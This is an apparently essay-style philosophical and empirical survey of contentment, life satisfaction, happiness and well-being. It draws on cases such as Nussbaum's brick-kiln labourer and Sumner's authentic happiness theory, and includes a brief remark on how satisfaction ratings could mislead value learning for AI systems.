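# Contentment, satisfaction and well-being, and what they mean for learning human values from stated preferences

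## What do contentment, satisfaction, happiness and well-being mean?

Contentment, satisfaction, happiness and well-being are overlapping terms for how a person's life is going, or how it seems to them to be going. Contentment is accepting one's present condition as enough, without actively wishing it were different. Life satisfaction is a favourable judgement of one's life as a whole. Happiness, as psychologists mostly use the word, is a state of mind. Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it. In everyday speech, people treat the four as near synonyms, usually without harm, because they tend to occur together. Philosophers have long studied cases in which a person has one without another, and the distinction now matters to governments too. By 2023, close to 90% of the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, collected data on life satisfaction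 in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025).

### A woman at a brick kiln

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) argues that not all of people's wants deserve the same weight. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian labourer at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma did not complain or protest; she "knew that this was how things were and would be".

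Silence is weak evidence of satisfaction. Jayamma may have been resigned, prudent or too tired to argue. Even if she had sincerely told an interviewer that her satisfaction with her life was 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, many outsiders would still think her life was going badly.

Her answer of 8 shows that she judges her life satisfactory. She may not feel good, since a person can endorse a life with many painful days. She may not be fully content either, since plenty of people would answer 8 while looking hard for a better job. Her answer also doesn't settle whether she is faring well, which is what the outsiders dispute.

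The outsiders' first complaint is probably that the kiln is unjust, which is a moral charge against the people who run it. Whether the injustice makes Jayamma's life go worse *for her* is a separate question. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood distinguishes moral questions from questions of well-being with the example of Korva, a student who loves meat and comes to think that eating it is wrong. If she gives it up, her meals, her friendships and her health all suffer. Heathwood concludes that she would lead a morally better life but be worse off.

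### Two senses of "happiness"

A psychologist looking at Jayamma's rating might say she is happy, while a philosopher brought up on Aristotle might say she is not. They could disagree about this while agreeing about her mood, her wages, her health and even how good her life is for her, because they are using "happy" to mean two different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) separates a psychological sense, in which "happiness" is a descriptive term like "depression" or "tranquility", from a sense in which it means a life that goes well for the person leading it. On this account, objecting that life satisfaction cannot be happiness because achievement also matters to a good life confuses the two senses.

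Some disputes about whether a person was happy are really about what is good for a person, so a definition of the word can't settle them. In the entry's example, someone who thinks that well-being consists in getting what you want may say that Genghis Khan had a happy life, while someone who thinks a life of evildoing is impoverished will deny it. A rough test of which sense a speaker has in mind is whether they could add, without contradiction, that happiness is worthless. Someone who thinks only fools are happy can say this if they mean happiness as a psychological state, but the remark makes no sense if they mean well-being.

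Ordinary speakers do not strictly observe this boundary. In a series of studies, Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, examined whether people apply such terms based on someone's inner state or their outer circumstances. Inner states mattered far more, not only for "happy" but also for "doing well" and "good life". Because this finding is about how people use words, it cannot show that circumstances are irrelevant to well-being. But it does mean that a researcher who asks Jayamma whether she is doing well may get a report on her state of mind.

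Official definitions also differ. The World Happiness Report defines well-being as a person's inner subjective state, while the OECD treats subjective well-being as one component of well-being, alongside income, health and safety. Jayamma's low pay in itself lowers her well-being under the OECD's definition, but under the World Happiness Report's it matters only if it changes how her life feels to her. It is safest to use "happiness" for the state of mind and "well-being" for a life that goes well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* recommends "well-being" partly because we can sensibly ask what is good for a plant, but hardly whether it is happy.

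### Three theories of well-being

A theory of well-being is an account of what is good for people in itself, rather than what merely leads to something good. Heathwood illustrates the difference with a lottery winner who loses all the money in a foolish investment. The win was no benefit because it brought none of the things money usually brings. So if equal pay would make Jayamma better off, it would do so by leading to something that is good for her in itself, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Derek Parfit sorted their answers into three families in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against this sorting but concedes that it is now standard.

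**Hedonism.** Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For Jeremy Bentham, a pleasure's value depends on its duration and intensity. Jayamma's 8 is then mainly evidence of how much pleasure and pain she feels. Her life is going well if she mostly enjoys her days, even though her wages are unfair, and badly if her days hold more pain than enjoyment, however she rates it. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you liked, such as that of writing a great novel, without your actually doing it. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a big mistake, which suggests that we want more than experiences. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure when they care about things other than pleasure, so our distaste for the machine is a useful habit but a poor guide to what is good for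 us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being warns against treating the machine as a quick refutation of hedonism.

**Desire theories.** Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On the simplest version, if Jayamma does not want a promotion, she loses nothing when her employers refuse it. The same entry tests such views with the case of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of those lives. He might well have been better off in one of them. Some theorists therefore appeal to what a person would want if fully informed, and a fully informed Jayamma would presumably want equal pay. But if she does not want it now, giving it to her now fulfils no desire she has. The entry argues that a theorist who insists it would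 still benefit her has adopted an objective list and is using desires only to find out what belongs on it.

**Objective list theories.** Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. James Griffin's list has accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations; Nussbaum's includes health, bodily integrity, practical reason and play. Jayamma's rating of 8 does not make up for anything she lacks from such a list, though it may reflect items she has. Critics find this view elitist. Heathwood describes Ira, who kept up friendships through his twenties because he had been told to. He got nothing from them that he wanted or enjoyed, and after dropping them he wondered why he had waited. Heathwood concludes that nothing is good in itself for a person if it leaves her entirely cold, a principle known as the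 resonance constraint. The argument would be weaker in Jayamma's case, because she has never had equal pay and so has not been able to find out whether it would leave her cold, as Ira did with friendship.

Parfit also sketched a hybrid theory, on which a person benefits from having worthwhile things that they strongly want. Life satisfaction theorists, who hold that well-being consists in judging one's own life favourably, would take a sincere 8 more or less at face value. Heathwood thinks the choice between objective and subjective theories makes little difference to policy, because most people want and enjoy the things on the objective lists. That seems right about most people, but the choice may matter more for someone who has stopped wanting those things.

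### How surveys measure satisfaction

The most common measure of life satisfaction is a single question. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) words it as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). According to its guidance for interviewers, the question measures a considered evaluation rather than the respondent's current emotion. The guidelines also recommend reporting the share of people who answer 4 or below as having low life satisfaction. Separate questions cover feelings, such as how much of the previous day the respondent felt happy, worried, calm or sad. An exhausted Jayamma could therefore give her 8 and also report feeling miserable the day before.

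Psychologists often prefer the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985. Respondents rate their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7, so totals run from 5 to 35, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Two of the statements are "I am satisfied with my life" and "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." The other three cover whether the respondent's life is close to their ideal, whether its conditions are excellent, and whether they have got the important things they want. On the English form, *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), a total of 20 is neutral and 31 or more is "extremely satisfied".

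These statements do not all measure the same thing. Suppose Jayamma gives 6 to being satisfied and 6 to changing almost nothing, but 3 to being close to her ideal, 3 to having the important things and 2 to excellent conditions. Her total is 20, which is neutral on this longer scale, even though she scored 8 out of 10 on the single question and has not changed her mind.

In the Cantril ladder question, respondents imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom the worst, and say which step they stand on. The World Happiness Report bases its ranking on this one question, which the polling company Gallup puts to more than 100,000 people a year in about 140 countries. The question does not mention happiness or satisfaction. A person who places herself on the fourth step can still be satisfied if she thinks that step is good enough.

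It is hard to tell how much the wording matters. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares the ladder with the satisfaction question in the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of 22 countries whose respondents answered both. Egypt came near the top on satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder, and the two rankings correlated at just under 0.6, where 1 would mean an identical order. But when Gallup put both questions to the same people between 2007 and 2010, the rankings correlated at 0.92. The satisfaction question alone produced rankings that correlated at only 0.56 between the Global Flourishing Study and another large survey, the World Values Survey, so something about how each survey is run must also be affecting the answers. The paper concludes that country rankings are unstable, but that research on which circumstances go with higher or lower ratings is more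 reliable.

### Adaptation, preference and value learning

Hedonic adaptation is the return of mood or satisfaction towards its earlier level after circumstances change. Early research suggested that even a disabling accident or a lottery win affected people only briefly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on happiness, most researchers now think those claims were exaggerated, and that people do adapt but disability, among other things, can have lasting effects. Hedonic adaptation changes how people feel about what they have, whereas an adaptive preference is a change in what they want, shaped by what they can get.

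A stated preference is what a person says they would choose or prefer. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's actual choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being, economists turned to choices because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure. But choices only provide evidence about the options a person has. If Jayamma walks to the kiln every morning, an economist may infer that she prefers it to her other options. The economist can't infer from this whether she would prefer a different job at equal pay, because nobody has offered her one.

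Value learning means inferring what people value from evidence such as their choices, comparisons and ratings, so that an AI system can act on those values. Developers often use this evidence to train a reward model, which scores the system's outputs.

An AI system that learned from Jayamma's rating of 8 would have accurate data about her satisfaction. But if its designers treated that rating as a measure of her well-being, the data would give the system no reason to count equal pay as much of an improvement. Her rating could also rise to 9 because her life got better or because she lowered her standard, the level a life must reach before she calls it satisfactory, and the rating alone wouldn't show which had happened.

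## Is satisfaction with one's life part of being happy?

If Jayamma sincerely rates her life 8 out of 10, whether she is also happy in the psychological sense depends on what happiness is. Many philosophers, and some of the researchers who run the surveys, think that being happy just means being satisfied with your life. If they are right, the 0-to-10 question measures happiness directly; otherwise it measures something that usually but not always accompanies happiness.

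The life satisfaction view concerns happiness over a stretch of life, such as a happy childhood, rather than passing good moods. Heathwood gives the example of a dog that wags its tail when a favourite visitor arrives. The dog is happy, but it never considers its life as a whole, so its happiness can't consist in life satisfaction.

### Why identify happiness with satisfaction?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on happiness lists two main attractions of defining happiness as life satisfaction. One is that satisfaction covers the whole life. Adding up good and bad moments ignores their order, but people seem to care about order and to value a happy ending more than a happy middle. *An improved whole life satisfaction theory of happiness* (Suikkanen, 2011) describes an Olympic athlete who trains gruellingly for four years. She may feel miserable for much of that time and still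 look back on it as happy, because she could give herself wholeheartedly to what she wanted.

The other attraction is that satisfaction depends on the person's own priorities. A woman who cares more about her work than her comfort can judge her life by her work, and nobody else's opinion overrides hers. This fits the liberal idea that each person should be the one to judge how well their life is going for them.

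Defenders of the view disagree about what kind of state satisfaction is. Some think it is a person's judgement that her life matches her ideal plan for it. Others think it is a feeling of pleasure in the life she has lived. Still others require both, so that her degree of happiness is some function *f*(*p*, *q*), where *p* is how closely she thinks her life matches her plan and *q* is how much pleasure she takes in the match. The disagreement matters a good deal when a person's judgement of her life differs from her feelings about it.

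### Can a satisfied person be miserable?

In *Happiness* (1974), the philosopher Theodore Benditt holds that a person is happy throughout a period if and only if she is satisfied with her life throughout it. On his account, she is satisfied with her life if and only if she is disposed to feel satisfied with it when she considers it.

Benditt points out that "satisfied" can mean either that a person will settle for something and make do with it, or that the thing gives her satisfaction. Benditt's definition of happiness uses the second meaning, but contentment may amount to no more than settling. A worker who has resigned herself to the brick kiln could truthfully report high satisfaction on a form and still not be happy by that definition.

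The feeling must also have the right cause. A job can make someone feel contented, as a hot drink on a cold day can, but on Benditt's account she is satisfied *with* her job only if the feeling comes from her judgement that the job meets her expectations and that what she gets from it is worthwhile. So a life full of good meals and quiet evenings need not be a happy one, even for a person who wanted nothing else, because she may not find it satisfying once she has it. Someone who judges that his career is going to plan but feels nothing isn't satisfied with it either.

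Thomas Carson published a reply in 1978, and Benditt answered it that year in a short rejoinder, *Happiness and Satisfaction*. Carson returned to the subject at greater length in *Happiness, Contentment* (1981), which argues that being contented with one's life is neither necessary nor sufficient for being happy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benditt denied that anyone could be satisfied with her life while living in deep distress.

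The usual test case is a suffering artist. Suppose she is poor, sleeps badly and spends most weeks close to despair. She doesn't much care how she feels, because she thinks her paintings are worth it, and she affirms her life wholeheartedly. She seems satisfied with her life, but most people would hesitate to call her happy.

One reply to the counterexample relies on Benditt's definition, which requires the artist to feel satisfied when she judges that her life is going well. If her despair is deep enough, she may approve of her life without feeling anything, like the man with the successful career. In that case she was never satisfied, and the counterexample fails. This is a fair reply to anyone who bases the case only on what the artist says. But it doesn't show that the case is impossible, because the definition only requires her to feel satisfied when she considers her life. She might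 feel real satisfaction when she looks over her canvases every Sunday evening and still be wretched the rest of the week.

Benditt needs a further claim about psychology to rule that out, and other defenders of the satisfaction view have made it. Vitrano (2006), in *The Structure of Happiness*, quotes Richard Brandt's view that a happy man will not be subject to gloom, anxiety or depression, because he will not have these feelings if he likes the total pattern of his life. Vitrano agrees and, following Jean Austin, adds that nobody can be "depressed, but happy", because depression implies negative feelings about one's life.

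Brandt's claim is probably false. People can become depressed with no complaint about how their lives have gone, and some find that having no reason for it is one of the worst parts. Austin's remark about language is more convincing, but it supports Carson. If "depressed, but happy" is a contradiction, and a person can be depressed while satisfied with her life, then happiness requires something besides satisfaction.

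But a person can be physically miserable and still happy. Vitrano describes a woman who tried for nearly a year to conceive and is now pregnant. She vomits for months and can hardly eat, yet she has never been happier. Few people would object to that description. So whether the artist is happy depends on what she is suffering from. If it is a cold studio and an aching back, she can be happy, and the satisfaction view explains why. If it is despair, Carson seems to be right that her approval of her life does not make her happy. A satisfaction theorist can consistently insist that people who don't care about their feelings are happy in their own fashion, but would then have to call a despairing woman happy.

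Carson's other claim is that contentment isn't necessary for happiness. An example would be someone who is happy without being satisfied with his life. Heathwood suggests a man who is in good spirits on most days but thinks poorly of his life and is wholly dissatisfied with it. This case is less clear, because it's not obvious whether to call someone happy if he enjoys nearly all his days but thinks they add up to nothing. A better example is someone in good spirits who has no opinion of his life at all.

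### People who never take stock

Benditt anticipated the difficulty and argued that normal adults do assess their lives. People make plans, and it is hard to make plans without noticing whether they are working. Few people review their lives deliberately, but it would be strange if someone could not give an assessment when asked. The task is also easier than it sounds, because the assessment depends mostly on a few things, such as work, family, friends and standard of living. On Benditt's view, babies and animals are happy in a different sense, which we recognise from their behaviour.

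Suikkanen sets out the objection, which the philosopher Fred Feldman pressed with two invented characters. One of them, Timmy, is active and cheerful, always busy with something he enjoys, and never thinks about his life. If happiness requires an actual judgement that one's life matches one's plans, Timmy isn't happy, because he has never made one. The requirement is even less plausible for happiness over a whole life, since no human being could have a fairly full awareness of everything from birth to death.

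The theory could be amended to use the judgment Timmy *would* make if he considered his life. Feldman replies that Timmy might judge it worthless. He might find self-examination depressing, or adopt a demanding ideal in the process and decide that his life falls short. The amended theory would then imply that he is unhappy now, even though he is cheerfully doing something else. Feldman's other example is a philosopher absorbed in her work. If someone interrupted her to ask about her life, she would be annoyed, and her annoyance would lead her to conclude that her life was not going to plan. But because the interruption caused her annoyance, the annoyance is not evidence that she was unhappy before.

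Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. A theory commits it when it explains something by what would happen if some condition held, but meeting that condition would change the thing being explained. Suikkanen gives the example of being furious after losing a game of squash. If you were fully rational, you would want to shake your opponent's hand, and it would go fine. In your actual state, you would walk up to her and hit her, so it's a bad idea to do what your rational self would do in your place. Michael Smith's solution is to ask what your rational self would advise you to do in your actual state, which in this case is to keep your distance.

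Suikkanen applies the same solution to happiness. In this account, an idealised version of Ann, called Ann+, knows what Ann likes, wants and values and how her life has gone so far, and draws up the best plan for Ann's life. Ann is happy to degree *n* if Ann+ would judge that Ann's actual life matches this plan to degree *n*. Ann herself doesn't have to think about any of this. Timmy's idealised version knows that he likes being busy and that self-examination would make him miserable, so the plan includes no self-examination, and Timmy's life matches it well. The philosopher's idealised version plans for a lot of philosophy and few interruptions.

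### Satisfaction as an attitude or a disposition

Suikkanen's account avoids the problem raised by Feldman's cases, but it gives up much of what made the theory a theory of satisfaction. Benditt had already treated satisfaction as a disposition, which seems reasonable, since a person can be satisfied with her marriage while she is thinking about the gas bill. But Benditt's disposition is a fact about the person's own mind, and you can get evidence of it by asking her. On Suikkanen's account, the approval that counts comes from a hypothetical adviser, and the person herself may have no tendency to approve of anything. Timmy, for example, would say that his life is worthless if you asked him.

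The adviser's judgement depends on how well a life fits the wants, likes and values of the person living it. This fit is close to what desire theorists mean by well-being. Suikkanen accepts this, and says that if a desire theory is correct, a high level of well-being might require only this kind of happiness. Suikkanen also allows a version in which the adviser knows which lives are objectively good and plans accordingly. In that version, nobody could be happy without a high level of well-being.

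Cases of deception show that happiness, on this account, depends on more than a person's state of mind. Benditt considers a man who is satisfied with his marriage because he wrongly believes that his wife is faithful. If the man died tomorrow, Benditt thinks, we would not hesitate to say that he had been happy, though deceived. But the man's adviser would know about the affair. If the man wanted a faithful wife, and not just the belief that he had one, his life falls short of his plan, so on this account he is less happy than he thinks. Suikkanen similarly concludes that a person who wants real friends and achievements is not happy inside Nozick's experience machine, whatever she feels.

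In an opposite example from Vitrano, a writer named Joe has sent his manuscript to ten publishers and is anxious and mildly depressed about the rejections. The tenth has accepted it, but the letter is lost in the post. Vitrano uses the example against the theory that happiness is getting what you want, but it is nearly as much of a problem for Suikkanen's theory. Unless Joe's plan for his life gives great weight to how he feels, the acceptance brought his life closer to that plan, so Suikkanen's theory implies that he became happier even though nothing changed in his mind.

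Suikkanen has two replies to cases like Feldman's Tammy, who is miserable because she has a falsely low opinion of how her life is going. One is that she may at least not be completely unhappy, since much of what she cares about is in place. The other is that she may also want to be informed and to enjoy her life, in which case the adviser would rate her life lower and agree that she isn't happy. Suikkanen counts this flexibility as an advantage of the theory, but it also makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can always answer a counterexample by saying that the plan was different.

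Adding the adviser answers the objection that satisfaction is not necessary for happiness, but it doesn't answer Carson's other objection, the case of the artist. According to Suikkanen, an ascetic who places no value on pleasant feelings would have a plan with few of them, and so could be happy without feeling happy. The same is true of an artist who doesn't mind despair.

Benditt thinks felt satisfaction is essential to happiness, so he also cannot appeal to the satisfaction Timmy would feel hypothetically. As Suikkanen says, it would be strange if a hypothetical person's feelings were required for an actual person's happiness. Benditt could say that Timmy is happy in the way a young child is, but that seems a little desperate, since Timmy is a grown man who is just busy.

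### Judgements made on the spot

Both an actual attitude and a disposition to approve must be fairly stable to count as happiness over months or years. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack argued that people answer survey questions about their lives by putting together a judgment from whatever comes to mind, rather than by recalling a standing opinion. In the supporting studies Heathwood describes, participants reported greater satisfaction after finding a dime on a copying machine, sitting in a pleasant room, or watching the German football team win. They also rated their lives more highly when a person with a visible disability was present, presumably because they compared themselves with that person. Participants gave extra weight to whatever an earlier question had brought to mind.

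Even without such nudges, people may summarise experience badly. Researchers asked patients having a colonoscopy without sedation to rate their pain throughout, and afterwards to rate how bad the whole procedure had been. The overall ratings mostly reflected the pain at the worst moment and at the end, and the length of the procedure made no difference. Heathwood reports that Ed Diener and colleagues found the same pattern when people evaluated whole lives.

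A hedonist can say that the dime gives its finder a small pleasure and so adds a small amount to her happiness. A satisfaction theorist seems to have to say that the coin made her whole life happier. But Benditt argues that a man who is satisfied with his career only after a few drinks isn't happy, because being happy requires a disposition to feel satisfied in general, not merely in special circumstances. Similarly, the finder's inflated answer is a poor report of her happiness, so it doesn't refute the theory. The deeper worry is that people may have no such general disposition and may only give answers produced by their circumstances at the time.

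Later studies make that worry less pressing. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, compared the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day they answered. Most weather conditions made no difference, and the few effects they found were tiny. Yap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, ran nine experiments on whether a temporary mood changes how people judge their lives, and found weaker and less consistent effects than the early experiments had suggested. Sunny weather or finding a coin probably has little effect on most people's ratings.

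This doesn't prove that people already have an opinion of their lives before they are asked. They could form a new one each time and still give much the same answer, because the few things that matter most to them haven't changed. That would be enough for Benditt, who only needs a reliable tendency. It wouldn't answer Daniel Haybron's separate objection that where people set the standard for a good enough life may be arbitrary.

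### Pleasure, emotion and the mixed views

Hedonists about happiness, who need not be hedonists about well-being, hold that a person is happy if she experiences more pleasure than pain. On this view, Timmy is happy and the despairing artist isn't, which are the expected answers in Feldman's and Carson's cases. Being pleased with your life is a pleasure, so satisfaction counts toward happiness, but it has no special status. Displeasure at the state of your life reduces your happiness as much as equally strong displeasure at the state of your motorcycle.

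Hedonism counts too many pleasures and pains toward happiness. Haybron (2001) argues in *Happiness and pleasure* that many mild pleasures, such as eating a cracker, are not part of happiness. Even intense feelings may not affect it. Heathwood explains that a person who gets brief, intense headaches and has learned not to dwell on them may suffer a lot of pain without being any less happy. Feldman, who defends hedonism and attacks the satisfaction view, accepts that the cracker adds a little happiness.

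Haybron prefers to identify happiness with a person's emotional condition as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that includes joy and sadness, absorption in what one is doing, and states such as tranquillity and confidence. Moods count even when the person isn't attending to them. Someone in deep distress might keep so busy that most of her hours are pleasant, apart from the occasional quiet moment when she breaks down in tears. Unlike an emotional state theorist, a hedonist may have to call her happy. The cracker is also no longer a problem, because it normally doesn't change one's emotional condition. Heathwood doubts that all happiness is emotional. A man who sees his train coming can be happy that it is coming without feeling any emotion about it.

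Ordinary usage doesn't settle which of these views is right. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, complains that researchers call life satisfaction "happiness" when the everyday word refers to how people feel. People often do use the word that way, but they also use it for satisfaction with their lives, and the Stanford entry concludes that the ordinary notion is "something of a mess".

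On mixed views, both satisfaction with one's life and good feelings count towards happiness. Many researchers work with "subjective well-being", which combines satisfaction with life, satisfaction with parts of it such as work or marriage, and positive and negative feelings. Wayne Sumner's theory of happiness combines a judgement that one's life is going well with a feeling of fulfilment. Mixed views can differ on the hard cases, depending on how they combine the components. If happiness requires both approval of one's life and good feelings, the artist isn't happy, but neither is Timmy. Heathwood describes a more permissive version, on which enough of either makes a person happy and more of either makes them happier. On this version Timmy is happy, and the artist might be too, if her approval were strong enough to outweigh the despair.

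The cases probably fit best with a mixed view, on which good feelings are essential to happiness and satisfaction adds to it. Timmy is happy, and would be happier if he could look at his life and like it. The pregnant woman feels sick, but she is happy because she is also overjoyed. The despairing artist is not happy, though she would be even less happy if she also thought the paintings were worthless. On this view, satisfaction is part of happiness for people who take stock of their lives, but it isn't enough without good feelings.

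In *Is Happiness Mere Contentment?*, the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven takes a mixed view, based on how people arrive at their ratings. Veenhoven treats happiness and life satisfaction as the same thing, an overall evaluation of one's life, and argues that people draw on two sources to make it. One is a comparison between their life and the standards they have picked up from society. Veenhoven calls this cognitive component contentment, meaning how well a life measures up to those standards, not acceptance of one's lot. The other source is how people generally feel, which signals whether their basic needs are being met.

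Several findings suggest that people's ratings of their lives don't depend on comparison alone. Being better off than others affects these ratings no more than being well off does. Most people rate their lives positively, whereas ratings based only on comparison might be expected to settle around neutral. People also can't always explain their ratings, which is easier to understand if they base them partly on their mood.

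This evidence concerns what goes into a rating, and a satisfaction theorist could accept all of it and still hold that happiness is the overall evaluation and mood only one of its causes. But if Veenhoven is right, it helps explain why satisfaction and good feelings so often occur together, and it makes any single rating harder to interpret. The artist might rate her life 6 because she judges it a triumph but feels terrible, and her neighbour might give the same 6 because he feels fine but thinks he has fallen short. A researcher would have to ask about their feelings separately to find out which of them is happy.

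## Does being satisfied make a life go well?

When the British Treasury appraises a policy by its effect on well-being, it mainly measures how satisfied people say they are with their lives. As Plant notes in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (2025), researchers favour this measure partly on principle, because it lets people judge their own lives. But if well-being doesn't consist in that judgement, a policy could raise satisfaction without making anyone better off.

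Wayne Sumner's 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* is the best-known defence of a life satisfaction theory of well-being. Sumner doesn't take every satisfied answer at face value, and most of the theory's difficulties come from deciding which answers to discount.

### Sumner's theory

In the earlier *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) agrees with the hedonists Bentham and Mill that nothing can make your life better or worse for you unless it somehow affects your experience. But Sumner also accepts Nozick's point that people often want more than experiences, which hedonism ignores. Sumner still thinks that reality isn't always better than simulation, and that an occasional evening on the holodeck in *Star Trek*, which simulates any scene you like, needn't make your life worse. Sumner objects to hedonism because it settles whether reality matters to people's lives without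 regard to their own views about it.

In Sumner's 1996 theory, well-being is "authentic happiness", and a person's own point of view on her life determines whether it is going well for her. Sumner identifies that point of view with her happiness, which combines a favourable judgement of her life with a feeling of fulfilment. Her satisfaction counts towards her well-being only if it is authentic, which requires it to be both informed and autonomous.

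### The partner's affair

Sumner illustrates the information condition with a person who is satisfied with her life only because she doesn't know that her partner is unfaithful. Suppose she would rate her life 9 out of 10. A hedonist has to say that her life is going as well as it feels. Sumner says that she is endorsing a life she mistakenly believes she has, and that if she would be deeply dissatisfied on learning the truth, her life isn't going well for her now.

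According to Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, the condition requires her to know only about the parts of her life that clearly matter to her, and she is well enough informed when no further information would change her evaluation. This limit matters because all satisfaction rests on incomplete information, as *Happiness and Ignorance* (Blog of the APA, 2018) points out. Friends criticise us in private, and illnesses develop unnoticed. Most of these facts probably wouldn't change most people's evaluations of their lives.

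If the woman finds out, she might decide that the whole marriage was a farce, or that the years were good even though her partner cheated. Sumner holds that neither reaction is the right one and that how to judge the marriage is up to her. The theory can therefore discount her score of 9 without assuming that fidelity is good for everyone. LSE's *Knowing What's Good for You* draws a stronger conclusion from a similar case, in which a woman called Delphine lives happily with a partner who deceives her. On that account, the deception is bad for Delphine even though she is unaware of it, and her partner knows better than she does how well her life is going. Sumner could agree that the partner knows something relevant, but on his view, whether the deception makes her life worse depends on how she would respond to learning of it.

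However, this means that what counts is the rating the woman would give if she knew of the affair, rather than the one she gave. Petersen objects that even with that knowledge, she may not have a settled view. Say she learns of the affair at forty and decides her thirties were wasted. At sixty, with different values and the same information, she thinks they were good years. Both verdicts are informed and autonomous, and Sumner's theory doesn't determine which one is correct. If the latest verdict always counts, how well she fared in her thirties could keep changing for as long as she lives.

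Petersen also considers false beliefs that make people miserable. A man points a gun at your head, says he will kill you on the count of ten, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, and you wouldn't have been frightened if you had known. Sumner's condition seems to imply that your terror can't count against your well-being at the time, because it rested on a false belief. That is hard to accept, because those ten seconds were awful for you and finding out about the toy doesn't change that.

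It would be more plausible to hold that false beliefs reduce the value of satisfaction without cancelling it. An example of Petersen's supports this. You have time to visit one of two dying patients, and you would go only to ease your conscience. One would be overjoyed, because he wrongly thinks you like him. The other knows you don't and would be slightly pleased. Sumner's theory implies that only the second would gain anything from your visit, which can't be right. But as Petersen observes, if the first patient's mistaken joy does him some good, being informed is not necessary for well-being.

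### Whose standards?

More information may not help a person whose values were shaped by people who wanted her to be satisfied with little. Sumner added the autonomy condition for such cases, which include many adaptive preferences. On this view, the problem is that she never had the chance to form her own values, not that her values are mistaken. Calling them mistaken would make the theorist the judge of what is good for her.

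The theory then needs a way to tell which values are her own that she could accept herself. Sumner favours an approach like that of the philosopher John Christman, who asks whether the person would have resisted a value if she had paid attention to how she was acquiring it. In *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, Hawkins suggests that this might work for one of the characters in the 2005 film *Water*, which is about Hindu widows living in poverty and isolation in the 1930s. She hears that families invented the rules for widows to save the expense of feeding them, and by the end of the film she is helping a seven-year-old widow to escape.

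But Hawkins also imagines a girl whose loving parents bring her up to serve men. They forbid her to talk to neighbours who think differently, and her school punishes girls who show independence. Even if she had noticed what was happening, she would have resisted only if she already distrusted one-sided teaching. She has no reason to distrust it, because she trusts her parents, so her values pass the test.

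Other people undervalue themselves although nobody has indoctrinated them. Hawkins gives the example of Quoyle, adapted from the novel *The Shipping News*. Quoyle is awkward and unusually sensitive to rejection, and he puts up with a wife who robs and humiliates him. He knows he could divorce her, but full information about his options might not help, because he doesn't think he deserves better. A theorist could treat people's judgements as authoritative only if they have a reasonable level of self-esteem, but we mostly decide what level is reasonable by whether people's choices seem bad for them. The condition would then depend on the theorist's own idea of a good life. If the theorist sets a weak condition, the person's judgement is authoritative even when it looks badly distorted. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's account of authenticity leads to an extreme form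 of subjectivism.

### Good, or good enough?

Even when a person is informed and has values of her own, her satisfaction may be weak evidence of how well she is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Haybron's argument for this. People value many things that have no common unit, so someone with a good marriage, a stalled career and a bad back could rate her life a four or a seven, and her values may not determine which. To be satisfied, she also has to decide what rating is good enough, and her values may not settle that either. She could reasonably be satisfied with a two, or dissatisfied with anything below a nine.

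People may then set the standard low because they admire gratitude, or high because they dislike complacency, and these reasons have little to do with how their lives are going. You might be very satisfied with your life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion, without being mistaken either time.

Haybron imagines two countries. People in the first are satisfied with anything short of agony, so nearly all of them report high satisfaction. People in the second expect a great deal and report that they are dissatisfied. The dissatisfied people could still be better off, judged by what they themselves care about. Satisfaction and well-being can also differ within one life. A cancer patient may be more satisfied than he was before the diagnosis because he now cares more about fortitude and gratitude. He might still say that his life is going worse than before, or even badly, and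 be glad to have it.

Plant thinks none of this should worry a committed life satisfaction theorist. If each person is the authority on her own life, she can add up its parts however she likes and set the standard wherever she likes, and this freedom is what made the theory attractive. People also do more than sort their lives into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. In surveys, between 96% and 99% of respondents answer the question on a scale from 0 to 10, and differences in their scores predict behaviour. For example, people who report more dissatisfaction with their jobs are more likely to leave them. Plant calls it inconsistent, on the life satisfaction theory, for a person to be satisfied with a life he thinks is going badly, because he would be judging that his life was going well and badly at once.

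The first reply is fair, at least to someone who accepts that people have this authority. The survey evidence is less relevant. It shows that the numbers are informative, but numbers from two countries could both be informative even if people there used different standards. The charge of inconsistency seems wrong. The cancer patient can consistently judge that his life is not very good and that it is good enough for him. Plant thinks only the first judgement matters. A theorist may agree, but then asking people how *satisfied* they are is the wrong way to measure well-being. The ladder question, which asks how close their lives are to the best possible, would be better.

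### A desire theory in disguise?

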